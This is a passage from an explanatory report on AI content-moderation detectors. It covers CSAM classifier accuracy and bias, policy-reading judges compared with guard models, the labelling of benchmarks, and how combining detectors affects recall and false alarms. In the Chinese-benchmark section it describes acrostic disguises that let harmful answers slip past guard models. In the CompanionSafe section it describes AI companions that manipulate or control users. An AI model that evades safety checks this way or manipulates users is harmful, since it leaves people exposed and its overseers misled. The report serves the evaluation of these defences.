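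Press accounts disagree about what the 48% measures. UA.News describes it as a fall in false flags. Business Standard, El Observador and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's announcement, describe it as a fall in all flags. We can use OpenAI's other figure to help decide which reading is right. In the invented example below, the existing tool flags 1,000 images, of which 200 show abuse.

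| | Existing tool | New tool, if all flags fall by 48% | New tool, if false flags fall by 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images flagged | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless images flagged | 800 | 320 | 416 |
| All images flagged | 1,000 | 520 | 616 |
| Precision | 20% | 38.5% | 32.5% |

If the total number of flags falls by 48% and the number of abusive images flagged stays the same, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92, which matches "about twice as likely". If only false flags fall by 48%, the increase depends on the old tool's precision. The factor is 1.62 in the example, and it approaches 1.92 only if nearly everything the old tool flagged was harmless. The 48% figure therefore almost certainly refers to all flags, and false flags must have fallen by more than 48%.

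OpenAI estimates that the difference would let a reviewer open about half as many images to find roughly the same amount of abuse. When choosing which version to launch, a developer with a better classifier could instead keep the reviewers' workload constant and find more abuse.

"Roughly the same number" compares the new tool with the old one, but it doesn't give the recall of either, because nobody knows how many abusive images are in live traffic. In 2025 OpenAI said that its experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. If the company ran this comparison the same way, no reviewer saw the images that both tools missed, and the result would have been the same however many there were. The existing tool may have been Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using on uploads in 2025.

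### Precision at the partner companies

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video service invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which supplies moderation software, found the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

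The 72% measures precision in one production test. El Observador reports it as the share of all alerts that reviewers confirmed, but Newsroom America specifies high-confidence flags, where precision should be highest. An operator that also reviews medium-scoring images should expect lower precision. The other 28% may not all have been innocent pictures, since reviewers could have recognised some as known material or been unable to judge the person's age. SafetyKit's 90% is a kind of recall, and it means little without knowing how many harmless drawings the classifier also flagged.

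The figures from fal and invideo AI could differ widely even if the classifier had the same error rates at both companies, because precision depends on the base rate. The odds that a flagged image is abusive equal the odds that any image is abusive, multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. A precision of 72% means odds of about 2.6 to 1, which is about eight times the odds of 1 to 3 at 25% precision. With the same classifier error rates, precision would therefore fall from 72% to 25% if abusive images were about an eighth as common. This calculation illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't explain the companies' results, because a ban is not the same as a confirmed image.

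For the same reason, precision on a test set is weak evidence of precision in use. According to ROOST, the card includes a warning about this. Each operator has to measure precision on its own traffic before it can decide how many reviewers it needs.

### Which children the classifier misses

OpenAI reported performance by estimated age, race and sex. The card's most troubling result is that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported.

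The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%). An overall recall figure could have hidden this difference. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that, if the test images resemble real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. The card also reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children.

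The cause is not yet clear. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, or the images in that group may differ in other ways, such as the child's age or the picture's quality. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is all that a classifier can use. A breakdown by skin tone, with age and image quality held constant, would help separate these explanations.

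If the missed images scored just below the current threshold, lowering it would recover many of them. Otherwise, only better training would help. OpenAI relies on data from other organisations, so it may not be able to fix the problem alone. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, may have different gaps, but their developers have published no comparable figures, so it would be a mistake to switch to one of them on the assumption that it is fairer.

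### Why this harm needs a specialist

Because of the law, a specialist detector has an advantage with CSAM that it lacks with other harms. Qu and colleagues could collect violent and sexual pictures from the web to compare detectors, but in most countries nobody can lawfully do the same with CSAM. OpenAI says that in the United States it is illegal even to red team a model with CSAM, including simulated CSAM. The company therefore cannot repeat its April 2026 test of image safeguards for this harm.

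An operator that asked a general-purpose model to apply a written CSAM policy would therefore have no lawful way to test the policy on real examples and revise its wording. A developer that works with NCMEC can at least train and test on confirmed cases. OpenAI wants clearer legal protection for this kind of work and has supported a New York State bill that would provide some.

The material is also hard to define. An adult-content filter can ignore age, but here age may be the only difference between a legal picture and a serious crime. A generated person has no date of birth, so a reviewer or detector can only judge how old the person looks. Thorn adds that ordinary adult-content filters may miss signals specific to abuse material. Thorn's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but its claim is consistent with the weaknesses of the proxy method.

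Missed detections and false alarms can both do great harm. New material is the category most likely to show a child whose abuse is still going on, so a miss can leave that child without help. A false alarm can lead to a false accusation. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to ban any user who tried to upload or generate CSAM and report them to NCMEC. In November 2026, it added a milder response to some attempts to find abusive material, in which ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. A mistaken report to the authorities would harm an innocent user far more than a day's pause, which is a strong reason to have a trained person review each flag before anyone acts on it.

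### Why a specialist is not enough

The legal barrier that favours a specialist classifier also makes the developer's claims about it hard to check. All the published results for OpenAI's classifier come from OpenAI or from companies that tested it as partners. Customers cannot build a test set to verify these results, nor can university laboratories without special access. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by its first scientific fellow, Rebecca Portnoff, and says it wants OpenAI to take part.

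The classifier also leaves some forms of abuse unexamined. According to the card, OpenAI has not tested it on video, so companies that run video generators cannot assume that the still-image results apply. It also does not read conversations. OpenAI has found users trying to get its models to write sexualised stories about children, and others uploading CSAM as part of a fictional roleplay. Finding such stories requires text detectors. Grooming, in which an adult gradually gains a child's trust in order to abuse them, may only become visible over many messages. OpenAI recommends combining hash matching, classifiers, text signals, human review and limits on repeat offenders, with the mix depending on the product.

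In April 2026, François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercially available classifiers for unknown CSAM. Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API made up the vast majority of the third-party classifiers that platforms disclosed using. With so few competitors and high switching costs, suppliers had little commercial reason to publish the error rates that would help buyers choose.

François and colleagues argue that every supplier should publish a model card that reports results for photographs and generated images, for video and stills, and for children of different ages, sexes, skin tones and regions. Without these results, they say, safety teams set thresholds badly, assign reviewers poorly and sometimes abandon useful tools. They also blame the lack of technical transparency for halting several child-safety programmes in the European Union.

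Suppliers have reason to hesitate before publishing a gap like the one in OpenAI's card, because doing so invites criticism and perhaps legal liability that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the gaps exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and say that greater transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition. François works at ROOST and is an author of both articles, so they are not independent. Still, the 61.3% figure supports the case for transparency, because a safety team that knows about it can send more borderline images to reviewers or press OpenAI for a fix. A team that uses an undocumented classifier cannot know whether it needs to take such steps.

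A model card is still the developer's own account, and readers cannot tell from it whether a competitor's classifier would have done better on the same images. To compare them, a body with lawful access to the material would have to run every supplier's classifier on one hidden test set. Counting reports to hotlines could not replace this test, because ROOST expects reports to rise as more companies install detectors, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

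## Judges that read a written policy, compared with trained guard models

The law largely settles what counts as child sexual abuse material, but for most other content each service writes its own rules and keeps revising them. The rules can be long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports word counts of 3,014 for Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 for X's, 10,643 for TikTok's and 26,298 for Meta's. A detector trained on last year's rules keeps enforcing them until someone retrains it. The alternative is a detector that reads the current policy along with each item.

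### Learning a policy and reading one

When developers fine-tune a guard model on a fixed list of harms, its weights encode both the categories and the labellers' judgments about what belongs in them. A detector that takes its policy at run time receives the rules as text, followed by the item to check. The operator can change its behaviour by editing that text, without changing the weights.

Suppose a neighbourhood app has two rules: no threats and no alcohol sales. A user posts a photograph of six bottles with the caption "Home-made cider, £3 each, collect from my porch". The post breaks the alcohol rule. If the app later deletes that rule, the correct verdict on the same post becomes "allowed".

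| Detector | With the alcohol rule | Without the alcohol rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy correctly | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Learned in training to flag alcohol sales | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Has no concept of alcohol sales as a harm | Allowed | Allowed |

A tester who tries only the original policy can't tell whether a detector is applying the written alcohol rule or one it learned in training. The tester has to run the same post under both the original policy and the altered one and see whether the verdict changes.

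Deleting a rule is often the harder test, because a model may still flag content that it learned to classify as harmful during training. Qu and colleagues therefore trained PerspectiveVision on some prompts that omitted the category an unsafe image belonged to. General-purpose models also learn to treat certain content as harmful, so they may not follow a policy they are given.

### Shieldstral's yes-or-no questions

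In July 2026, the French company Mistral released a guard model meant to work with any policy. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reduces moderation to answering a yes-or-no question about a piece of content. Each request contains an instruction that sets how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text, image or both. The model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the score is e^yes / (e^yes + e^no). If the number for "yes" is 2 higher, the score is 0.88. The default threshold is 0.5.

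This format let the team combine public datasets that use incompatible lists of harms, since any label can become the answer to a question. It also let them train on contrasting pairs, so the cider post, for example, would appear once with "Does this post offer alcohol for sale?" and the answer yes, and again with "Does this post offer tobacco for sale?" and the answer no. A model that has only learned to recognise suspicious posts would get one of the two wrong, because answering both correctly requires using the question.

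Public datasets rarely separate neighbouring harms this finely, so the team used a language model to make more pairs. It took a harmless text, rewrote it to break one rule but not a similar one, and wrote a question about each. This produced about 4.4 million of the 54.1 million training examples. The team could not generate unsafe images the same way, so they varied the questions about images, using about 2,000 phrasings. Roughly 30% of these were inverted, as in "Is this image safe from violence?"

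Calvi and colleagues measured the effect of each step, using questions about categories that differed from the training categories. Before safety training, the model never answered yes. After training on public data alone, it reached 90.8% precision but only 46.0% recall. Adding the generated pairs raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 75.9%. Averaging the weights of three versions of the model then gave a better balance, with 92.0% precision and 85.7% recall.

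Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on the final test of unfamiliar policies and averaged 84.9% on the standard text benchmarks. On three image benchmarks, including UnsafeBench, it averaged 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next-best model, OmniGuard. These are good results for a model with only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). It did worse in some languages. On users' prompts, its F1 was 91.4% in English but 55.5% in Indonesian.

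Mistral ran all these tests itself, and language models wrote and checked the items in the unfamiliar-policy test. Some of the intended answers are debatable. For example, one item describes a kidnapping but is labeled as not describing deliberate physical harm, and a careful reader might well disagree. The test also used one fixed question for each category, so it does not show how much the score would change if an operator worded the question differently.

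OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from 2025, also takes a policy at run time but handles only text. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes it much slower than a model that outputs one word. In Mistral's tests, the 20-billion-parameter version matched Shieldstral on the text benchmarks and beat it on unfamiliar policies, with an F1 of 94.1%.

Its results also varied with how broad the category was. It scored 90.1% on hate speech and 94.5% on discrimination, but 65.0% on "group attacks", the heading that covers both. The broader question may have been ambiguous, and the examples it had to reject may have been harder, since at that level they were attacks on individuals. Either way, an operator can't assume that one broad rule will work as well as two narrow ones.

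### Moderating real posts on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues tested detectors on the policy of a working platform, Bluesky, using 4,000 posts that contained text and often images. The posts came in four groups of about 1,000 each: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities. Two of the researchers independently labelled every post, and a third settled most of the disagreements.

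Bluesky's nine labels cover pornography, sexually suggestive content, sexual cartoons, nudity, graphic media, self-harm, rudeness, intolerance and threats. Many of them mark content that Bluesky allows if it carries a label, so a "harmful" post in this study is one that needs a label, and Bluesky would not necessarily remove it. Bluesky applies the first six automatically, using scores from Hive's image classifier and fixed thresholds, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Human moderators apply the other three.

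The researchers gave general models different amounts of Bluesky's policy. The shortest version only defined the labels, in 242 words. The researchers could add Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for moderation, and detailed rules on what each label includes and excludes to this version. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft the rules for the automated labels from Hive's documentation.

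They also tried teaching models by example, giving them the label definitions and ten past Bluesky decisions for each label, but not the detailed rules. The most typical posts for each label worked best as examples.

The table covers the random posts. The published rates are consistent with 988 posts, 24 of them harmful, so the results can be converted back into counts.

| Detector | Guidance | Harmful posts caught (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged (of 964) |
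|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | – | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 16 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | Full policy | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | Typical examples | 22 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 21 | 56 |

The general models caught far more posts than Bluesky's system did, a difference too large to be chance. Under the full policy, the general models' recall differed by only two posts.

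Majumdar and colleagues emphasise F1, on which Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky 0.22. But Bluesky raised no false alarms, and a platform that labels posts automatically may give false alarms more weight than F1 does. Gemini wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless posts, a rate that would mean about 15 million false alarms among the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected between March and December 2025. None of the three general models in the table flagged any of the verified organisations' posts under the full policy, but those posts were presumably easy to classify.

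The study concludes that examples bring no gain over instructions, which is correct for F1. For Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, though, adding examples worked rather like lowering the threshold: the models caught more harmful posts but raised about twice as many false alarms. Checking the whole collection with GPT-5.6 Terra cost $63 with the full policy and $2,001 with typical examples.

Choosing examples that resembled the post under review raised the false positive rate on random posts across ten models to 28.7%, from 13.6% with typical examples. A harmless post with a swear word will be matched with ten rude posts that also contain swearing, which could make the harmless one look rude too. Bluesky's past decisions were not always good precedents either, because the researchers thought that about 16% of the posts it had labelled were safe.

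### Guard models under their own rules and Bluesky's

The same study ran Llama Guard 4 twice, first with the list of harms it was trained on and then with Bluesky's policy instead. It ran Shieldstral only with Bluesky's policy. For comparison, it gave that policy to Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2, general models from the same companies.

| Detector and policy | Random harmful posts caught (of 24) | Random harmless posts flagged (of 964) | Posts by verified organisations flagged | F1 on unlabelled lookalikes |
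|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 10 | 104 | 15.3% | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 12 | 62 | 4.5% | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 20 | 46 | 2.0% | 0.76 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 23 | 315 | 7.3% | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Bluesky policy | 21 | 75 | 1.6% | 0.75 |

Llama Guard 4 did better when given Bluesky's policy, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, but it still did worse than the general model. It often missed rude posts, graphic media and nudity, even though the policy defined all three. This is what to expect from a model that learned different boundaries in training and only partly adjusts to new ones.

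Shieldstral caught more of the harmful random posts than any other detector in the two tables, but it flagged a third of the harmless ones. In the test on functional visual harm, it caught 44% of the harmful images with no false alarms. The setup on Bluesky may explain much of the difference between these results. The researchers asked ten questions about each post, one for each of the nine labels and one for other unsafe content, and flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. If each question wrongly flags 3.9% of harmless posts and the errors are independent, ten questions together wrongly flag 33%. A higher threshold for each question would probably reduce the false alarms, but the researchers did not try one. They also gave Shieldstral a full policy as its instruction, whereas its training instructions mostly set a task and a level of strictness.

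Both general models are much larger than the guard models they were compared with. Llama 4 Scout is much larger than Llama Guard 4, and Mistral Small has 24 billion parameters to Shieldstral's 3 billion. Majumdar and colleagues call Mistral Small the base model of Shieldstral, but Mistral built Shieldstral from a different, 3-billion-parameter model. The results therefore support choosing the larger general models for this job, but they don't establish that fine-tuning for moderation made the smaller ones worse.

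On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which are clear violations, Shieldstral and Mistral Small both had an F1 of 0.91. Llama Guard 4 was more precise on these posts than Llama 4 Scout (92% against 87% with Bluesky's policy) but missed far more violations. The general models were better at telling ordinary posts from harmful ones and at recognising violations that Bluesky's system had missed.

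### Readable reasons and borderline verdicts

Results also varied by label. In the tests with examples, the "rude" label accounted for 43% of false alarms on random posts. For sexual content, models usually agreed that a post needed a label but not on which one. Where Gemma 4 chose "sexual", another open model, Qwen3.5, often chose "porn". Human assessors preferred Gemma's choice in 89% of those cases.

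When one model labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe, the two assessors agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. With so little agreement, no detector can score well on such posts by a shared standard. The main labels had the same weakness, since the two annotators of the random posts initially disagreed on 31 of them, more than the 24 that were finally labeled harmful.

A general judge can at least show where the policy is unclear. One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence. Qwen3.5 passed it and quoted the passage that allows provocative political commentary. The policy doesn't specify which passage takes priority. A guard model's score of 0.55 would not have revealed this conflict, which whoever writes the rules can fix with a sentence.

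The explanations are weaker evidence of how a model reached its verdict. The researchers asked for them in a second message, after the verdict, so a model could have given a plausible justification that played no part in the decision. Gemma 4 never quoted half of the 177 rules. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post, but adding a rule to a long policy does not guarantee that the model will use it.

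Verdicts also depended on how much of the policy the models received. The verdict stayed the same at every level of detail for 95% of the random posts with Gemma 4 and 96% with Qwen3.5. Each model's verdict changed on about 40 to 50 posts, which outnumbered the 24 harmful posts in the sample because harm was rare.

General judges from outside suppliers are also subject to the supplier's own safeguards, which can block requests. Google's safeguards blocked some requests before they reached Gemini, because the posts to be moderated contained the kind of material those safeguards exist to stop. This affected at most 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled in the tests with the written policy, and up to 11.4% in the tests with examples, which add more such posts to each request. The open models refused no requests, and an operator can run them on its own machines, but they are not cheap to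 run at scale. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images a minute on one high-end graphics processor. Bluesky's users wrote about 2,600 posts a minute over the study period, so keeping up would take more than 50 of these processors.

### Conversations with AI companions

A newer test, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers harms that most guard models were never trained to detect. AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, can manipulate a user or try to control whom the user sees, often without abusive language. The test's 13 categories include these behaviours alongside familiar ones such as hate speech and self-harm.

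The team generated the conversations automatically. Gemini 3.8 Flash played users with different backgrounds and tried to provoke a particular harmful behaviour, while ten models, including Gemini itself, played the companion. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the companion had shown that behaviour and identified the turns where it did. Each conversation with a harmful reply could supply two items, one ending with the first such reply and one ending just before it. The team used 16,846 items to fine-tune Llama Guard 3 into a model called CompanionGuard and kept 857 for testing (528 harmful and 329 safe).

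Liao and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which readers can use to calculate recall and the false positive rate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the 13 categories and "safe", so it also measures whether a detector identifies the right category of harm. All the detectors in the table received the 13-category policy.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 74% | 27% | 68.3% |
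| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 44% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 73% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 36% | 51.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 46% | 19% | 37.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16% | 3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 30% | 14% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest F1 for telling harmful from safe, at 78.6%, but it flagged nearly everything, including about 241 of the 329 safe items. Its F1 is still high because 62% of the test items are harmful. The safe items are difficult, since most come from conversations in which the simulated user was already pushing the companion towards a harmful reply. A judge that reacts to the user's message instead of the companion's answer would get them wrong.

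The guard models without companion training missed most of the harm. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored zero on disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity. When they were given the new policy instead of their own, their F1 for detecting any harm fell from 35.4% to 26.4% for Llama Guard and from 56.1% to 43.7% for Qwen3Guard. On Bluesky, however, the newer Llama Guard 4 had improved when given the platform's policy. Adding a new policy to a fixed-list guard model's prompt may not improve its detection, so an operator has to test each combination of model and policy.

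The general judges recognised these harms much better, though unevenly. All three scored between 79% and 81% on infidelity, slightly above CompanionGuard's 76%. On disregard, none scored above 13%, and CompanionGuard scored only 24%. A companion can be dismissive to varying degrees, and a one-sentence definition probably leaves too much to interpretation.

CompanionGuard's lead shows that a small specialist model can beat much larger general models on the material it was trained for. However, the lead comes partly from matching this test's conventions, because the training and test items came from the same process. On 1,391 real companion conversations labelled with the same 13 categories, its macro-F1 was only 19.1%, compared with 17.3% for the original Llama Guard 3 with the policy. On a second collection of 2,123 real conversations, with fewer categories, it reached 41.5% against 23.3%.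 The team did not run the general judges on either collection, so it is unknown whether their scores would have dropped less.

### Seven guard models in Chinese

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models recognise harmful answers in Chinese when the question disguises its purpose. They wrote 538 risky questions and statements and applied 21 disguises to produce 8,877 more. Four language models each answered all of them, giving 37,660 question-answer pairs. Seven guard models, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, then classified the answers.

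No guard model had both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate, so an operator has to decide whether missed harmful content or false alarms matter more before choosing a model. The false positive rate in this benchmark is the share of safe answers to risky questions that a guard model flags. It may overstate false alarms on ordinary traffic, because a risky question can lead a guard model to flag the polite refusal that follows it.

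Two of the disguises used acrostics, in which the first character of each line spells out a message. Both lowered the recall of all seven guard models. Each line of such an answer can be harmless, so a detector that judges only the apparent meaning has nothing to flag. The disguises also led the answering models to produce harmful content. In one acrostic task, 976 of 1,076 answers were harmful according to the reference labels.

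The benchmark did not score any general judge. It used them to supply the reference labels.

### When models label the tests

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each judged every answer in the Chinese benchmark. If all three agreed, their verdict became the label, and human experts checked a random 20% of these cases. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 4.8 decided, and experts checked 40% or 80% of the cases, depending on how much the three disagreed. An expert's decision replaced the models' verdict. This focuses human effort on cases where the models disagree, but leaves about four-fifths of their unanimous mistakes uncorrected.

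A detector that makes the same mistakes as the model that labelled the test can rank above a more accurate detector. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful items, and the labelling model marks 80 as harmful and 20 as safe. A detector from the same family that flags exactly the same 80 will appear perfect. A better detector that flags all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms, so its measured precision will be 80% and it will rank lower.

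Models from one family are likely to share mistakes because they often share training data and methods. Benchmarks in this field often use the same model or family in more than one role. In the Chinese benchmark, one DeepSeek model helped to label the answers of another. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests for the functional-harm benchmark and then did best at detecting the results. In CompanionSafe, Claude Sonnet 5 supplied the labels and was also one of the judges under test.

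Claude made the CompanionSafe labels, but when it was tested as a judge, its answers differed from them on 28% of the items. For labelling, it was given the full conversation and the behaviour to look for, but as a judge it was given only part of a conversation and a list of 13 categories. A high rate of agreement with people on labelling is therefore poor evidence of how the model would do as a judge with different instructions and context.

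Liao and colleagues compared Claude's labels with human labels on 390 conversations. Agreement was 0.95, compared with 0.47 for UnsafeBench's labellers on the same scale. It was lower, at 0.79, for the conversations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash played the companion, where people found only about six harmful cases. The comparison covered labels for whole conversations and did not check whether Claude had found the right turn. The "safe" items depend on that, because each one is safe only if nothing harmful happened earlier in the conversation.

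A judge might also be lenient towards its own outputs. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the conversations in which it had played the companion, it found about two harmful ones, while people found six. But it also found fewer than people did in the conversations with GPT-4o mini, so it may be lenient towards all outputs, and six cases are too few to tell.

Removing the hardest items can also inflate detectors' scores. Yang and colleagues labelled 465 answers "disputed" and left them out when they scored the guard models. Nearly four-fifths of these came from two disguises that involve encoded text. Leaving them out is reasonable because there is no agreed label to score against, but a live service has to either show such content or block it.

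## Combining detectors and what each layer costs

Many operators run more than one detector because one can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how the operator combines the detectors and on whether they make mistakes on the same items.

### When either detector can block

In the simplest arrangement, two detectors check every item and either can block it, so harmful material gets through only if both miss it. Suppose detector A misses 40% of harmful items and detector B misses 30%. If the misses are independent, meaning that B is no more or less likely to miss a harmful item when A misses it, then 12% of harmful items (0.4 × 0.3) get past both, and the pair has a recall of 88%.

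If A misses 40% of harmful items and B misses 30%, and their misses are not independent, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It cannot exceed 30% because B catches the rest, and it reaches 30% if A misses everything that B misses, in which case adding A to B gains nothing. It is zero if the two never miss the same item. For example, suppose 100 harmful images consist of 60 nude pictures and 40 forged documents. If A finds all the nude pictures and no forgeries, while B finds all the forgeries and half the nude pictures, A misses 40 images and B misses 30, but together they catch every image.

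| Overlap between the misses | Both miss | Recall of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 12% | 88% |
| A misses everything that B misses | 30% | 70% |

The correlation between the two detectors' misses, r, describes the cases in between and is zero when the misses are independent. If the two miss rates are a and b, the share that both miss is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). With the miss rates above and r = 0.3, both miss about 19%.

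In OpenAI's April 2026 test of its image safeguards, 27 of the 685 forbidden images were missed by both the prompt check and the image check. If the two checks had erred independently, both would have missed about 20 of the same images. The correlation between their errors was about 0.08. This low correlation makes sense because a prompt and a picture contain different evidence.

False alarms also add up, because the pair blocks a harmless item whenever either detector flags it. If A wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and B wrongly flags 2%, the pair wrongly flags between 2% and 3%, or 2.98% if the errors are independent. On a service with a million images, 1,000 of them harmful, adding A to B would catch 180 more harmful images and block about 9,800 more harmless ones, or about 54 extra false alarms for each extra harmful image caught.

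To test whether a second detector is worth having, an operator should raise the pair's thresholds until the pair has the same false positive rate as the better single detector, and then compare the pair's recall with that detector's.

### Why detectors miss the same items

Detectors trained on the same examples tend to have the same gaps. If a training set contains no painted nudes, or its labellers consistently marked a certain insult as harmless, every detector trained on it can make the same mistake. Guard models built on the same base model can also share weaknesses, even when their moderation data differ. If the base model cannot read small lettering in a picture, for example, fine-tuning it on a few thousand moderation decisions is unlikely to fix that.

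Some items are also hard for almost any detector. Suppose half the harmful items are obvious and half are subtle. A and B each miss 10% of the obvious ones, while A misses 70% of the subtle ones and B misses 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 40% and 30%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, 1% of the obvious items and 35% of the subtle ones get past both detectors. That is 18% of all harmful items, compared with the 12% predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates.

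Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on short videos. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug, alcohol or tobacco content, and failed to recognise a children's story as children's content when the storyteller wore a furry costume. A majority vote would have repeated both mistakes.

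### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a first classifier that uses little compute escalates suspicious items to a second one that uses more. The cascade catches a harmful item only if the first stage escalates it and the second confirms it. If the first stage has 95% recall and the second confirms 90% of the harmful items it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful items. Even a perfect second stage could not raise that above 95%, so operators usually set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms from it.

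The 90% in this calculation applies only to harmful items that reach the second stage. If the second detector instead had 90% recall on all harmful items, the cascade would catch between 85% and 90% of them. It would catch the most if the second detector also missed everything the first missed, because the two detectors' misses would then overlap instead of adding up. Shared misses therefore do less damage in a cascade than in a pair where either detector can block.

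The reason to accept lower recall is cost. If the first stage costs 1 unit per item, the second costs 50 and the first escalates 5% of items, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per item, compared with 50 for running the second stage on everything. The saving depends heavily on the escalation rate, and at 20% the average would rise to 11 units.

On the service with a million images, a 5% escalation rate would send 50,000 to the second stage. If the first stage had 95% recall, 950 of those would be harmful and 49,050 harmless. If the second stage then confirmed 90% of the harmful images and 1% of the harmless ones, it would catch 855 harmful images and raise about 490 false alarms, a precision of 64%.

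That is probably optimistic, because the harmless images that reach the second stage already looked suspicious. If the first detector misclassifies a medical photograph as pornography, the second may too. In the worst case, a second-stage detector that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless images would make all of those errors on images the first stage had escalated. The cascade would then raise 9,990 false alarms, and its precision would be about 8%. Operators should therefore measure the second stage's false positive rate on escalated items, not on ordinary traffic.

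### Routing each item to a specialist

An operator can also use the first stage to decide which specialist detector should examine an item. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (May 2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues introduced RouteGuard, a system that works this way, and a benchmark called GuardZoo. They argue that a single guard model has to learn boundaries that interfere with one another. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without the user's permission breaks a rule about agents, but the text of the exchange may contain nothing hateful, violent or criminal.

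GuardZoo contains 32,460 text items from nine existing datasets, including single prompts, conversations and records of what AI agents did. About half are unsafe, and 35% of the unsafe items belong to more than one category. RouteGuard divides the categories among five small expert models.

| Expert | Categories |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks; copyright violations; sensitive information about organisations and governments |
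| Physical harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social risks | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; controversial topics and politics; misinformation on ethics, laws and safety; sexually explicit and adult content |

The benchmark has a fifteenth category, terrorism and organised crime, which the paper's list does not assign to any expert. The list may just be incomplete, but the same omission in a working system would be a serious gap, because no expert could report that category.

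Mo and colleagues first labeled the items with three models from different companies: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on the item's safety and exact categories. This settled 20,133 items, and human annotators labeled the other 12,327. About 62% of the labels therefore come from agreement among models, which can make the same mistakes, although Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated.

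RouteGuard's router is a guard model that reads each item and lists the experts that should check it. The list can contain several experts, or none if the router classifies the item as safe. Each chosen expert identifies any violations in its own area, and the system combines their answers. No expert checks an item when the list is empty, so the router limits the system's recall as the first stage of a cascade does.

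### Whether one model can cover every harm

Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with single guard models that they had fine-tuned on the same data. They held out two of the nine sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, to test the systems on unfamiliar material. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Category macro F1 gives each category equal weight.

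| System | Category macro F1, familiar sources | Category macro F1, unfamiliar sources | Safe or unsafe F1, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 70.99 | 30.37 | 66.33 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 70.54 | 19.23 | 36.94 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, fine-tuned | 69.66 | 24.52 | 65.64 |
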